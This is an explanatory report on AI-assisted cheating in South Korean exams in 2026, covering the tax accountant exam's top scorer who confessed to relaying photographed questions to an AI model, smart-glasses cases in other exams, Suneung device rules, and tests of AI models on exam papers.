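# AI-assisted cheating in South Korean exams in 2026: the tax accountant exam and the Suneung

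## What are these exams, and what were the rules on devices?

On 15 November 2026, the top scorer in that year's South Korean state exam for certified tax accountants said in a YouTube video that he had photographed the questions with a hidden camera and got answers from an artificial intelligence (AI) tool. His confession led the government to tighten checks for the Suneung, the national college entrance exam, which about 490,000 people sat on 19 November. The top scorer has not stood trial.

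Candidates sat the tax accountant exam in April and July, according to ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026), but the confession came in November, in the same week as the Suneung. The Suneung's organisers had named AI glasses as a banned item on 30 June, before the second half of the tax exam, so the ban was not a response to the confession.

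### The Suneung

Suneung is the short Korean name for the College Scholastic Ability Test, or CSAT. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE) sets and manages the exam, and the education ministry issues the rules on misconduct. The exam on 19 November 2026 is officially the 2027 CSAT because it is named after the year in which successful candidates enter university. Some English-language reports don't follow this convention, so "the 2026 CSAT" can mean the exam of either November 2025 or November 2026.

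Reports give the number of candidates as about 500,000 or about 550,000, mostly because some count the people who sat the exam and others count everyone who applied. KICE received 551,864 applications. Of these, 355,391 came from pupils still at school, 173,706 from people who had already graduated and 22,767 from others, such as holders of a school-equivalency certificate, according to Financial News' *196,000 Repeat Test-Takers Take This Year's CSAT... Highest in 23 Years* (2026). For the first period, Korean language, 545,253 people had registered and 490,915 sat the paper, an absence rate of 9.97%, according to education ministry figures reported by 김 (2026), in *[2027 수능]국어 결시율 9.97%…지원자 줄었는데 결시자는 3042명↑*. These figures were provisional because four schools had yet to confirm their absences at 1:30 p.m. on exam day. The 6,611 applicants who were not registered for the Korean paper had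 presumably not chosen it. A cheating rate should be based on the roughly 491,000 people who sat the exam, not the number who applied.

For most candidates, the exam lasts from 8:40 a.m. to 5:45 p.m. Its five periods cover, in order, Korean; mathematics; English; Korean history together with social studies, science or vocational subjects; and a second foreign language or classical Chinese. Financial News' *The Decisive Day* (2025) gave this order for the 2025 sitting, and the 2026 exam kept the same subject areas and hours. Korean history is the only compulsory part, and a candidate who misses it gets no scores at all, according to *2027 수능 11월 19일 시행* (김, 2026).

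The scale of the Suneung makes it harder to police. In 2026 candidates sat the exam at 1,312 test sites with about 75,000 proctors, according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). The authorities suspend all takeoffs and landings for 35 minutes during the English listening test. They also delay the start of work and stock market trading to keep the roads clear.

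The usual explanation for all this is that the university a South Korean attends affects their job, social standing and even marriage, as ABC News reported. Admissions plans complicate that explanation a little, because most university places don't depend mainly on the Suneung. The Korean Council for University Education's *2027학년도 대학입학전형시행계획 발표* (2025) shows that 195 universities planned to fill 277,583 of their 345,717 places for 2027 (80.3%) through early admission, which rests mostly on school records, and only 63,195 (18.3%) mainly by Suneung score.

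The Suneung matters more than those numbers alone would indicate. Some early-admission courses also require minimum Suneung grades, so a pupil with an excellent school record can still lose a place by doing badly in the exam. Places awarded by Suneung score are also concentrated in the capital region around Seoul, where universities planned to fill about 32% of their places that way, compared with about 9% elsewhere. The Suneung is most of the application for a candidate who wants one of those places and lacks the school record for early admission.

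Suneung grades in English, Korean history and the second foreign language are based on fixed standards, but in the other subjects they depend on how a candidate ranks against everyone else. One false high score can therefore push an honest candidate below a grade boundary. A single case would make little difference overall among 490,000 candidates, but it could decide who gets into a popular course with a few dozen places.

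The exam is also held only once a year, on a Thursday in November, so anyone who does badly has to wait a year to retake it. More than a third of the 2026 applicants were no longer at school, the largest number in 23 years. People in the admissions industry told Financial News that this was partly because 2026 was the last sitting in the current format. From November 2027, Korean and mathematics will no longer have elective papers, and everyone will take the same social studies and science.

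### The tax accountant exam

The tax accountant exam is much smaller than the Suneung and leads to a professional licence. Certified tax accountants prepare tax filings for clients and deal with the tax authorities on their behalf. The Human Resources Development Service of Korea (HRDK), a public body, runs the exam along with many other national qualification exams, including the computer-based tests for technical qualifications that appear in Financial News' *The Shape of Those Glasses Looks Strange* (2026). KICE has no part in the tax exam, and the education ministry's Suneung rules do not apply to it.

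Candidates take the tax accountant exam in two stages. The first, in April 2026, was a multiple-choice test worth 400 points, and the second, in July, was an essay exam worth 800.

The essay format ought to make the second stage harder to cheat in, or at least riskier. A multiple-choice answer is just an option number, which takes a glance to read and a moment to mark. An essay answer is a page of reasoning, and a candidate who gets it from outside has to copy it out by hand while repeatedly consulting the source. The essay also preserves wording and method that an examiner can go back to later, whereas a multiple-choice sheet shows only which options the candidate picked.

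### How a camera and an AI model can answer a printed question

Generative AI is software that produces text or other content on request. Many current models accept images as well as text, so a user can photograph a printed question instead of typing it.

In an exam room, a small camera would photograph the page. A phone, or the camera itself, would send the picture over a mobile network or Wi-Fi to the computers running the model. The model would read the printed words, formulas and diagrams and write an answer, as it would for a typed question. The computers would then send the answer to something the candidate can see or hear, such as a phone screen or an earphone.

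The model is the only new part of this chain. A candidate with a hidden camera and an earphone could always have relied on a friend outside, but the friend had to know the subject, be free that day and keep quiet afterwards. A model can replace the friend, so only the candidate needs to know about the scheme. The candidate still has to give the camera a clear view of the page and take in the answer without a proctor noticing.

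AI smart glasses combine most of the equipment in one object that people already wear. They have a camera in the frame, a connection to an AI model, and a small speaker or in-lens display that delivers the reply. *Amid 'Cheating Alert' for AI Glasses* (Kim, 2026) describes how a pupil could use them to recognise an exam question and look up the answer. According to The Star's *South Korea reports first exam cheating cases using AI smart glasses* (2026), earlier models offered little beyond a camera and sound, while newer ones analyse what the wearer is looking at in real time.

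ABC News described the glasses as typically having thick, horn-rimmed frames, but these can pass for ordinary eyeglasses because thick frames are also in fashion. The Star reported that some models closely resemble ordinary eyeglasses, and a high school teacher told Kim that AI glasses look like the fashion glasses her students wear.

AI glasses were also new to South Korean shops. Meta launched its model there on 25 May 2026, and in June observers expected Samsung to release its own by the end of the year. That timing largely explains why exam authorities began writing rules about eyewear that summer. The Suneung's rules dealt mainly with glasses, but the tax exam's top scorer, whose case alarmed the country, confessed to using a concealed micro-camera and a smartphone.

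### The Suneung's device rules before November 2026

The Suneung banned electronic devices long before AI glasses became a concern, and the ban covered the glasses from the start. An education ministry official told Kim in June that the ministry classed them as electronic devices, like smartphones. In 2026, the authorities began to mention AI glasses by name.

KICE did this first in its detailed plan for the exam, announced on 30 June, which added AI glasses to the examples of banned items. The plan also put instructions for recognising them into the proctors' manual for the first time, as 김 reported for the news site Insight. A general ban already covered the glasses in law, but now candidates could no longer claim that they were not an electronic device, and proctors had some idea what to look for.

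KICE set out the penalties in its notice to candidates of 15 October, which 박 (2026) reported for the news site iNews24 in *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효...다음해 응시자격도 정지*. Candidates had to hand in wireless devices, including smart glasses and smartwatches, before the first period began. (A month later, ABC News listed handing in smart devices among the measures officials were still considering, but the October notice already required it.) Anyone who kept such a device and wore it during the exam would lose that year's result and the right to sit the next year's exam, even if they did nothing else with it. Anyone who brought in or carried a device without wearing it would lose only that year's result. Both penalties come from Article 19 of the ministry's regulations for the Suneung.

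Reports disagree about the lighter penalty. Jung (2026), in *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure*, wrote that possessing smart glasses without using them would also bring the one-year ban. The iNews24 account is more likely to be right because it follows the notice closely and names the clause that covers simple possession. In a separate report for the newspaper Segye Ilbo, *수능서 ‘AI 안경’ 쓰면 내년 응시도 제한*, 박 (2026) also distinguished wearing the glasses from carrying them.

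A candidate who lost only the 2026 result could try again in November 2027. The ban would delay that by a year, to November 2028, for university entry in 2029. Either way, the next attempt would be in the new format, without the electives the candidate had prepared for. The government has since proposed a ten-year ban.

Neither penalty requires proof that anyone cheated. A candidate who forgets a smartwatch in a coat pocket has broken the rule on carrying, and one who wears smart glasses through the mathematics paper with the power off has broken the rule on wearing. The rules are simple to apply in a crowded room because a proctor only has to show that the candidate had the device, not that it photographed anything or that an AI model supplied an answer. The number of people caught therefore reflects how many had banned devices, and is a poor guide to how many used one to cheat or had help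 from AI.

Enforcement relied mainly on visual checks by proctors. In October, the ministry was planning to have them inspect all candidates with glasses before each period, according to Jung. Under KICE's notice, they could also ask to check a pair of glasses during the exam. Proctors may not search a candidate's belongings without consent, according to ABC News, but the notice allowed them to treat a refusal to show glasses or other smart devices as itself serious misconduct.

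## What AI cheating had South Korean exams already seen?

Since at least October 2025, South Korean universities had been dealing with students who put exam questions to chatbots, and in May 2026 exam bodies began catching candidates wearing AI smart glasses. In most glasses cases, the exam bodies established that the candidate wore the glasses but not that an AI model supplied any answers.

### The October 2025 midterms

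The best-documented case was at Yonsei University in Seoul, in a third-year course on ChatGPT and natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language). According to Lee (2025), in *Mass cheating scandal at prestigious South Korean university Yonsei*, the course had about 600 students and ran online, as did its midterm on 15 October 2025. Students had to record their screens, hands and faces throughout the exam. Some moved the camera to hide what they were doing, and some pasted screenshots of the questions into ChatGPT. A review of the recordings after the exam revealed the cheating.

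Reports of how many students cheated range from dozens to hundreds because they count different things. Yonsei representatives said around 40 students had reported themselves, and the "dozens" in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1270* fits that figure. The hundreds come from a poll on a student message board, in which 211 of the 387 students who responded admitted cheating and 176 said they had worked alone, according to Times Higher Education's *Mass cheating case exposes South Korea's assessment crisis* (2025).

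Neither number is a good estimate. The poll's respondents chose to take part, and it asked about unauthorised help of any kind, so a student who got answers from a friend would count the same as one who used ChatGPT. The figure of 40 is probably too low, because confessing carried a penalty. KM Journal reported that the professor had promised a zero to anyone who confessed and warned that anyone who denied cheating could be suspended. The number of students whose recordings showed them using a chatbot would be more useful than either figure, but the reports don't give it.

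That same autumn, Seoul National University acknowledged that students had used AI tools in a statistics exam. Administrators considered cancelling the results and making everyone retake it. The exam took place on campus, so holding it in person had evidently not been enough to prevent AI use.

The Korea University case may not have involved AI, though it is often mentioned alongside these two. About a third of the 1,400 students in an online course shared answers in a group chat, which was already possible ten years earlier.

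It is also unclear how many students the universities punished. The AI Incident Database's entry mentions sanctions across the three universities, but the headline of one of the three news reports it lists described concrete disciplinary steps as elusive. According to Lee, 77.1% of the 131 universities that the Korean Council for University Education looked at had no formal AI policy to enforce.

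Robert Fouser, a former associate professor at Seoul National University, told Times Higher Education that handwritten exams were the only way to prevent AI cheating. That was reasonable advice for stopping students who had a chatbot open in another window, but it works less well against a candidate who can photograph a printed page.

### The first smart glasses cases

Proctors caught the first two people known to have worn AI glasses in the TOEIC, a widely taken test of workplace English, on 10 and 31 May 2026. Financial News reported that proctors found both pairs before the exam began, so no questions could have leaked. But in *AI glasses used to cheat on TOEIC exam in first case detected*, Na (2026) quoted an official of the Korea TOEIC Committee, which runs the test, as saying that proctors spotted the suspected wearers near the start and waited until the end to check, so as not to disturb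 the others. This account is more credible because it quotes an official. If it is right, both candidates may have sat through most of the exam with a camera facing the paper.

*AI glasses used in TOEIC cheating case in Korea for 1st time* (Park, 2026) reported that when the committee announced the cases on 9 June, it said its procedures were still under way and bans could run to five years. Na reported that the two had their scores cancelled and were banned for four years. The committee confirmed that they had worn the glasses at the test site, but nothing it made public shows that either got an answer from an AI model. It compares answer sheets for suspicious similarities after each exam, but it announced no such finding in these cases.

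Also in May, HRDK caught three candidates wearing smart glasses in its computer-based tests for technical qualifications, one each in Seoul, Mokpo and Daejeon. The exams included those for electrical and fire-protection engineers. Proctors checked the glasses because they looked odd, according to Financial News. HRDK cancelled the results, filed complaints with the police and withdrew questions that might have leaked. It also asked investigators to find out what data the glasses held and whether the candidates had actually used them.

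In the clearest use of AI that month, a candidate in Incheon, also sitting a technical qualification exam, was caught using ChatGPT during the test on an ordinary smartphone rather than glasses. This case attracted much less attention than the others, although it is the only one of HRDK's May cases in which the report names the AI tool and describes the candidate as using it.

HRDK had weaker rules to enforce than the Suneung's organisers. The rules for technical qualifications prohibited the use of electronic and communication devices but did not name smart glasses. HRDK wanted the rules to name them and to make possession alone count as cheating, as in the Suneung.

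In July, the Gwangju District Prosecutors' Office charged a suspect in their 40s with using AI glasses in a fire-protection engineer exam, the country's first criminal case of this kind, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The suspect may be the Mokpo candidate, since Mokpo is near Gwangju and one of the May exams was in fire protection, but Xinhua did not make that connection.

In a case reported in August, the Korea Financial Investment Association barred a candidate from all its exams for five years for cheating in the financial investment analyst exam with glasses that had generative AI built in. The account comes from OECD's *AI-Enabled Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Financial Analyst Exam*, a machine-written summary of news coverage. It says the candidate used the glasses to gain an advantage, but doesn't explain how anyone noticed them or how the association established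 what the candidate did with them.

### The university essay exams of October 2026

The next two cases came from the essay exams that some South Korean universities set for early admission, which are separate from the Suneung. Despite the name, these exams may require applicants for science courses to write out solutions to mathematics problems.

The University of Seoul held its essay exam for natural science applicants on 3 October. One applicant wore ordinary glasses while staff checked admission slips, then switched to smart glasses, which a proctor noticed. The university immediately removed the applicant from the room and barred them from its exam for three years, according to 박 (2026), in *"시험 시작하면 바꿔치기"…대입 논술 '스마트안경' 착용자에 시립대 '응시 3년 금지'*.

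A week later, on 10 October, much the same thing happened at Yonsei, in the mathematics essay exam for applicants to the natural sciences and integrated programmes. Staff had checked every pair of glasses before the exam, and one applicant wrote online that six proctors had examined theirs. The applicant who was caught passed this check in ordinary glasses, then changed into a pair with a camera and a battery during the exam. A proctor noticed that the glasses looked different and told the exam office, which confiscated them.

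Xinhua reported the Yonsei case as cheating with AI, but according to 박, the applicant admitted only to wearing the smart glasses. Someone who smuggles in a second pair of glasses and swaps them mid-exam very probably means to use them. However, the university had not publicly established whether the applicant photographed a question or received an answer, and as of 13 October it was still considering what to do.

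An applicant who cheated without being caught would have gained a lot. Xinhua reported that Yonsei had 14,452 applicants for 288 places, or about 50 for each place.

KICE's October 2026 notice set a one-year ban for wearing smart glasses in the Suneung, shorter than the bans of three years at the University of Seoul, four years for the TOEIC and five years for the analyst exam. The comparison is a bit unfair to KICE, because the Suneung takes place only once a year and matters to far more universities.

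### HRDK's cases in the autumn

HRDK had recorded five smart glasses cases by the end of June and six by the end of October. *Lawmaker seeks $4.9 mil. budget to detect AI smart glasses cheating* (Jung, 2026) gave the October figure two days before the top scorer's confession. On 16 November, the day after the confession, HRDK put the year's total at 12. The newspaper Electronic Times reported that HRDK had referred nine of them to the police or was about to. The table lists the cases that HRDK added in its 16 November statement and for which it described the circumstances.

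| Exam | Place | What staff noticed | What HRDK did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engineer, 25 October | Seoul | Candidate writing answers in smart glasses | Referred the case to the police |
| Estate agent, 31 October | Incheon | Candidate repeatedly touching their glasses | Treated it as cheating, without a police referral |
| Fire-protection engineer (mechanical), November | Busan | Suspected smart glasses; candidate refused a check and left | Voided the exam and planned a police referral |
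| Architectural engineer, 2026 | Ulsan | Candidate writing answers in smart glasses | Referred the case to the police |

HRDK did not refer the Incheon case because nobody had seen the candidate writing answers while wearing the smart glasses. This is an odd criterion, since seeing that wouldn't establish where the answers came from. In the gas engineer case, HRDK disclosed neither the make of the glasses nor how the candidate got information through them, according to the news site Wikitree.

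The gas engineer case also makes it hard to read a trend into these numbers, because HRDK caught that candidate on the first day it used "AI inspectors", extra staff who look for smart glasses and similar devices. It sent 221 of them to that day's engineer exams and 106 to the estate agent exam six days later. More cases in the autumn could therefore reflect more cheating or closer inspection.

### How much warning was there?

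The cheating began before Meta's South Korean launch on 25 May. Proctors caught the first TOEIC candidate 15 days earlier, wearing glasses available from overseas online retailers. The second, caught on 31 May, wore another company's model that was not yet on sale in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *TOEIC takers caught using AI smart glasses during exams in Korea* (2026). The launch presumably made the glasses easier to get and more familiar, but exam bodies needed to act before it.

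Some institutions had already taken precautions against AI cheating. Chung-Ang University's medical college banned AI glasses from its exams in September 2025 and told supervisors to watch for thick frames and for students who kept handling them, according to *As AI glasses get harder to detect* (Jung, 2026). *Stronger Measures Against Cheating on the Korean Language Proficiency Test* (The Asia Business Daily) reported that the rules for the 2026 test (TOPIK), taken mainly by foreigners, banned the use of AI, with two years' exclusion for violations. *Smart glasses, AI ushering in new era of cheating on college campuses* (Jeon, 2026) described a teaching assistant at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies inspecting students' glasses one by one during a midterm in April 2026.

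HRDK also anticipated the problem before there were any known cases. On 17 April, eight days before the first stage of the tax accountant exam, it warned its staff in a group chat to look out for smart glasses and small cameras. But its instructions to the exam's proctors didn't explain how to recognise smart glasses, according to *세무사 1차 감독 매뉴얼엔 AI 기기 안내 없었다* (이, 2026).

The TOEIC and HRDK cases were public by the tax accountant exam's second stage in July. The Suneung's organisers had even more time to prepare, with more than six months between the first TOEIC case and their exam, and they had banned AI glasses by the end of June. But they learned only in October, about six weeks before the exam, that a candidate could pass inspection in one pair of glasses and then wear a different pair during the exam.

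Universities were slower to respond. Jung reported that, as of August, Seoul National University had not yet discussed AI glasses, and Korea University, Ewha Womans University and Sungkyunkwan University had no specific rules on them. Chung-Ang's advice about thick frames was already becoming outdated, because Samsung had unveiled a slim pair on 22 July. That model has no display and works by voice, so proctors could not rely on seeing text in the lens either.

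These cases include only people who were caught, and they are unlikely to be typical. 이 (2026), in *AI 스마트 안경 부정행위 논란에... "국가자격시험에 별도의 'AI 감독관' 만들겠다"*, reports that the lawmaker Kim Tae-seon told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that proctors had found all five of HRDK's May and June cases by chance, because they saw a light on the glasses or heard a sound. Financial News had attributed the discovery of the three May cases to the shape of the frames. On either account, proctors caught candidates whose equipment was noticeable, so the count would miss anyone whose equipment was quieter or better hidden.

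That makes it impossible to calculate a cheating rate. HRDK expected about 470,000 people to sit its exams in the three weeks from 25 October, and a handful of known cases among them is consistent with either almost no cheating or a lot of it. Nearly all the cases involve glasses, which may reflect what proctors had learned to look for more than what cheats were using.

One confession is direct evidence that proctors missed people. On 15 November, the tax exam's top scorer became the first successful candidate in a state exam to admit cheating with such equipment, according to *Korea sees first AI cheating admission by successful state exam candidate* (Lim, 2026). He confessed to using it in the first stage on 25 April, 15 days before the first TOEIC case. Nobody in the exam room stopped him, and he did it again in July.

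## How did the top scorer in the tax accountant exam cheat, and how did it come out?

The top scorer, a 34-year-old man surnamed Han, came under suspicion because his marks were extraordinary and he had published them himself. No proctor noticed him cheating, and HRDK found no evidence of it when it looked into it afterwards.

### The scores

The first stage had 160 questions across four subjects, with each question worth 2.5 points. Han got 159 right, scoring 397.5 out of 400. He missed one question in public finance and got full marks in introductory tax law, introductory accounting and commercial law, according to 안 (2026), in *'99.38점' 세무사 수석에 AI 안경 의혹 확산…"2차시험 답안지 검토 중*.

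Han's 100 in tax law was the hardest mark to believe. The 16,856 people who sat that paper averaged 30.18 out of 100, and about three quarters of them scored below 40, which is an automatic fail. A table of marks for the 3,050 candidates who passed the first stage circulated on a message board. Apart from Han's 100, it showed nobody in the 90s, one person in the 80s and 32 in the 70s. The response to a freedom-of-information request confirmed that no other candidate had reached 90.

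The table below compares the 2026 results with those of the two previous years. *확산하는 AI커닝 의혹…세무사시험 고득점자 1년새 2명→66명 '폭증'* (최, 2026) reported the accounting figures, which come from statistics that HRDK gave to the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall top scorer's first-stage average | 85.625 | 81.875 | 99.375 |
| Overall top scorer's mark in introductory tax law | 82.5 | 72.5 | 100 |
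| Highest mark in introductory accounting | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Candidates with 90 or more in introductory accounting | 1 | 2 | 66 |
| Candidates with 90 or more in second-stage accounting, part 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Candidates with 90 or more in second-stage accounting, part 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first row overstates Han's lead because it compares him with the overall winners of 2024 and 2025. The second stage decides the overall winner, so they did not necessarily have the best first-stage marks. The highest first-stage averages from 2022 to 2025 were between 85 and 93, according to 박 (2026), in *3명→42명"…'AI 커닝 의혹' 속 변리사 2차 고득점자도 1년 새 급증*. Nobody averaged 90 or more from 2023 to 2025, so the 93 must date from 2022. Han's average was about six points above that, compared with 14 and 18 points above the last two overall winners. His tax law mark is still much harder to explain than his average.

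In the second stage, the essay exam, Han scored 663 out of 800, an average of 82.875. The pass mark was 49.75, and the top scorer in 2025 averaged 70.62. Han's marks were uneven, with 192 and 190 out of 200 in the two accounting papers but 167 and 114 in the two on tax law.

### How suspicion grew

HRDK published the list of successful candidates on 28 October, and accusations soon followed on Blind and DC Inside, two popular message boards. (A Reuters report, carried as AsiaOne's *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026), mentions "months of speculation", but there were less than three weeks between the results and the confession.)

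Jung (2026) reported in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* that Han posted his scores in an online community for tax accountants and described how he had passed by studying alone. He also wrote a blog about his preparation. Licensed tax accountants and tax lawyers then argued that his first-stage score was "close to impossible".

One of them, Kim Jae-hwan, a lawyer and tax accountant, tried the tax law paper. He gave himself about 40 minutes for its 40 questions, since candidates have 80 minutes for tax law and public finance together. He got 15 right, for 37.5 points, and said that some were guesses, according to 김 (2026), in *현직 세무사, 직접 시험 문제 풀더니 "100점은 신의 영역"⋯몇 점 나왔길래?*. More than ten of the questions needed calculations, and each of those filled a page. Kim had not spent months preparing, so his score doesn't show what a strong candidate could do, but the time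 pressure he described explains why even well-prepared candidates scored in the 70s.

Others saw a sign of AI use in the gap between Han's tax law marks in the two stages. He got a perfect mark in April but only 57% in one of the tax law essay papers in July. His best marks were in accounting, where the questions are mostly calculations. This was weaker evidence than the April score, because the two stages test tax law differently and 57% was still above the average needed to pass.

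The weakest evidence was a comparison of textbooks. Photographs on Han's blog showed books with almost no notes or highlighting, beside mostly blank sheets of paper. The runner-up's books were so worn that he had bought new editions. iNews24 reported that the comparison spread widely online, but a clean book in a photograph shows little about how its owner studied.

Most of the critics guessed wrongly that Han had used AI smart glasses, a natural guess after the cases of the spring and autumn. Electronic Times reported that the runner-up answered the rumours in a video on 12 November, saying that he hardly ever wore glasses and had not worn any in the exam. That was a good answer to the accusation about glasses, but it would not have ruled out the method Han later described.

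The government made the same assumption. The Korea Times' *Gov't vows zero tolerance against cheating with AI glasses* (2026) reported that on 13 November the Office for Government Policy Coordination promised zero tolerance of cheating with AI glasses and said it would seek an investigation of the tax exam.

### Han's denial

The Korea Economic Daily, a business newspaper, interviewed Han by phone for about 34 minutes on the evening of 11 November and published the interview three days later. According to Wikitree's summary of the call, he denied using AI glasses, which may have been true. He also called the suspicions absurd and gave an innocent explanation for his marks that he later admitted was false.

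Han said that there had been a lot he didn't know, but that he was good at guessing. When he was stuck, he said, he moved on, came back later and eliminated options until he could choose one. This is hard to reconcile with a single mistake in 160 questions. If he had narrowed ten questions down to two options each and then guessed, the chance of getting at least nine right would have been 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. With twenty such questions, the chance of making at most one mistake would have been about 1 in 50,000.

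He also doubted that AI could solve the actual paper in a few minutes. He said nobody had shown that it could, and that a chatbot had once taken five minutes to answer his question about a court precedent. By the next day, 안 was reporting that users of a message board had done it with AI and got full marks in tax law. On 14 November, a YouTuber wearing AI glasses scored 400 out of 400 on the first stage, according to *‘AI안경 낀 유튜버’ 세무사 시험쳤더니 ‘400점 만점’…“무섭다. 시험 이대로 괜찮나* (김, 2026).

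His best argument was that even if every suspicion about the first stage were true, it wouldn't explain how he came top in the second, which was an essay exam. This was reasonable at the time, because it is much harder to cheat in an essay exam, but it turned out that he had cheated in that stage too.

### HRDK's first inquiry

HRDK had begun looking into the case by 12 November. It asked the four proctors who had supervised Han, two in each stage, and none remembered any suspicious behaviour. It also reviewed its records of how the exams were run and marked. On 13 November it announced that it had found no concrete evidence of cheating.

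According to HRDK's seating records, Han sat in the middle of the second row in April and in the middle of the front row, directly in front of a proctor, in July. If his confession is true, he used a camera and received answers within a few metres of proctors.

The inquiry could hardly have cleared him, however. The exam rooms had no security cameras, so HRDK could not check the proctors' memories, which were four months old for one stage and nearly seven for the other. It had his marks, but they did not show how he got them. The only other physical evidence it had was his written answers from July, which it had sent to experts to compare with other candidates' papers.

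That comparison might have been informative, because a model's answers to essay questions can have recognisable wording or structure, and a candidate copying under time pressure may copy its mistakes. But Han confessed before HRDK announced any result. Until then, HRDK's only evidence was an improbable score, which justified a police investigation but probably wasn't enough to cancel his pass.

### The confession

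Han confessed on Sunday 15 November, four days after the phone call and one day after the newspaper published it. He wore a face mask and spoke in a 14-minute video on the YouTube channel of his lawyer, Lee Don-ho. According to Ganglani (2026), in *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal*, the video had more than 1.5 million views by the next day. Han also gave the Seoul police a written confession and promised to hand over his equipment.

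He said that in both April and July he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI tool and read the answers on a smartphone. He declined to give more details in public because he did not want others to copy him, but he promised to tell investigators everything, including how he had prepared and practised.

He said he cheated partly because of money. He had left a corporate job to run his own business and struggled, which he blamed on rising costs linked to the war in Ukraine. He also hated having disappointed his parents by giving up a good job, and hoped to make them proud by qualifying as a tax accountant. Not knowing how many years that would take made him "extremely anxious", Jung reported. He told his lawyer that he later felt overwhelmed by guilt, particularly towards the runner-up.

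Nobody can check these motives, and the suspect, who described them on his own lawyer's channel, had an obvious interest in seeming sympathetic. The motives explain why he would want to pass, but not why he would want to come top or why he then published his marks.

Han also admitted using the same method in the first stage of that year's exam for certified public accountants, a separate profession with its own licence. The critics had not accused him of this.

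### What is known about the method

Police later gave a somewhat different account of the equipment. They said Han photographed the questions with a camera concealed in an everyday object, and a phone hidden on his body sent the pictures to a laptop at his home. An AI model there produced the answers, which were sent back to a tiny display he carried, according to Lim (2026), in *South Korean police seek arrest warrant for tax accountant exam's top scorer*. In the video, Han had said he read the answers on the phone itself.

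The police version is probably closer to the truth, because it is later and more detailed, and Han had said openly that he was leaving things out of the video. But it comes largely from what he told investigators. Police had difficulty reconstructing the method because some of the devices he handed in were badly damaged.

On either account, the cheating required a connection between the exam room and the outside. It also had to work quickly, because candidates in the April exam had an average of one minute per question for tax law and public finance.

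Neither Han nor the police have publicly named the AI model. The message-board users who got full marks in tax law used Fable, one of Anthropic's models, but that isn't evidence of which model Han used in April or July. His single mistake is also unexplained. The model may have got the question wrong, the photograph may have been unreadable, or he may have answered that question himself. It is not known how much of his July essays he wrote unaided, so his 57% in one tax law paper can't be taken as a measure of his own ability or the model's.

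It is also unclear whether anyone helped him. He could have used this method alone, but someone at home could have operated the laptop or helped prepare the equipment. Han did not answer when reporters asked on 17 November whether he had acted alone, according to The Korea Times' *Top scorer of tax accountant exam apologizes for cheating before police questioning* (2026). He was silent again on 3 December, when reporters asked him on his way into court about an accomplice, according to The Korea Times' *Arrest warrant hearing held for top scorer in tax accountant exam* (2026). A suspect facing charges has good reason not to discuss his case with reporters, so his silence is not evidence of an accomplice.

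### What exposed him

Han's score made people suspicious, and his posts gave them someone to suspect and an account to question. By 13 November the government was also discussing a formal investigation, and that prospect may have done as much as the online criticism to make him confess. The exam's supervision played no part in exposing him, and HRDK's inquiry had reached no finding against him when he confessed.

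Han could easily have avoided attention. The second-stage pass mark was equivalent to 398 points out of 800, and he scored 265 more than that. He could have lost two fifths of his marks and still qualified, without coming top or having anyone ask who he was. In the first stage, he needed only 40 in tax law to avoid failing the subject, and a mark of 55 or 60 would have been good but not astonishing.

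A more careful cheat would therefore leave very little to notice. The accountant exam may be an example, since Han said he used the same method there, but the online accusations were only about the tax exam. If he had scored 65 in tax law and stayed off the internet, his cheating in both exams would probably have gone undiscovered.

Some politicians concluded from this case that many others had got away with cheating. Ahn suggested that the authorities should suspect organised crime, because the number of candidates with 90 or more in introductory accounting had jumped from 2 to 66, even though fewer people took the exam than in 2025. An easier accounting paper would produce the same result, and 박 notes that nobody has established AI cheating as the cause.

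The tax law marks count against Ahn's theory. If the other 65 had photographed the whole exam as Han did, many of them should also have had outstanding marks in tax law, since AI models could solve that paper too. Yet among everyone who passed the first stage, only one person besides Han scored 80 or more in it. Some of the 65 could have cheated only in accounting, or made deliberate mistakes in tax law, but dozens of people are unlikely to have done so. A few people could still have cheated without their marks standing out, and Han's case gives no way to estimate how many.

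Public suspicion is also a poor substitute for supervision because it falls on honest candidates too. The runner-up felt he had to publish his marks and show his books. According to Wikitree, people attacked the youngest successful candidate, aged 21, online and left abuse on his girlfriend's social media account, although nothing indicated that he had cheated. He responded by showing his face and posting photographs of dozens of textbooks he had studied from.

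## How well can AI models answer these exams?

By November 2026, the best AI models could get full marks on the Suneung if they had a clean copy of the questions. There is less evidence on the tax accountant exam, and it is mostly informal, but models seem to do about as well on it. For someone cheating with a good model, it is now harder to get a legible picture of the questions out of the exam room and the answers back in than to produce the answers.

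### Why a newly sat exam is a better test

Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where past exam papers are published with answers and worked solutions. A model that gets an old question right may have worked out the answer, or it may be reproducing a solution from its training data, which researchers call contamination. Someone cheating in an exam needs answers to questions that haven't been published yet, so a score inflated by contamination would overstate how much the model could help them.

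On 17 November 2026, Herald Business gave an AI model four questions from the previous year's Korean language exam without the literary text they were about, and the model got all four right. It may have worked out the answers from the options, as the newspaper reported. But the exam had been public for a year, so the passage or the answers could also have been in the model's training data.

The Suneung is a good test of AI models on exam day because a model released earlier cannot have trained on the questions. The exam's writers go into isolation about 40 days beforehand, without electronic devices or outside contact, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025). KICE posts the questions online on the afternoon of the exam. Answers soon appear online too, so a tester also has to keep the model from searching the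 web.

### The mathematics paper of November 2025

Pyeon and colleagues ran the most careful published test. They typed up the mathematics paper within two hours of its release and gave it to 24 models released before the exam. The models answered 46 questions: the 22 common ones and eight from each of the three electives. A human candidate takes only one elective, so has 100 minutes to answer 30 questions.

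With typed questions and Korean instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex was the only model to get all 46 right. Grok 4 missed one, and four others missed two. The three Claude models each got 37, and Llama 4 Maverick, in last place, got 10. (The paper describes its scores as points out of 100, but they match the share of questions that each model got right.)

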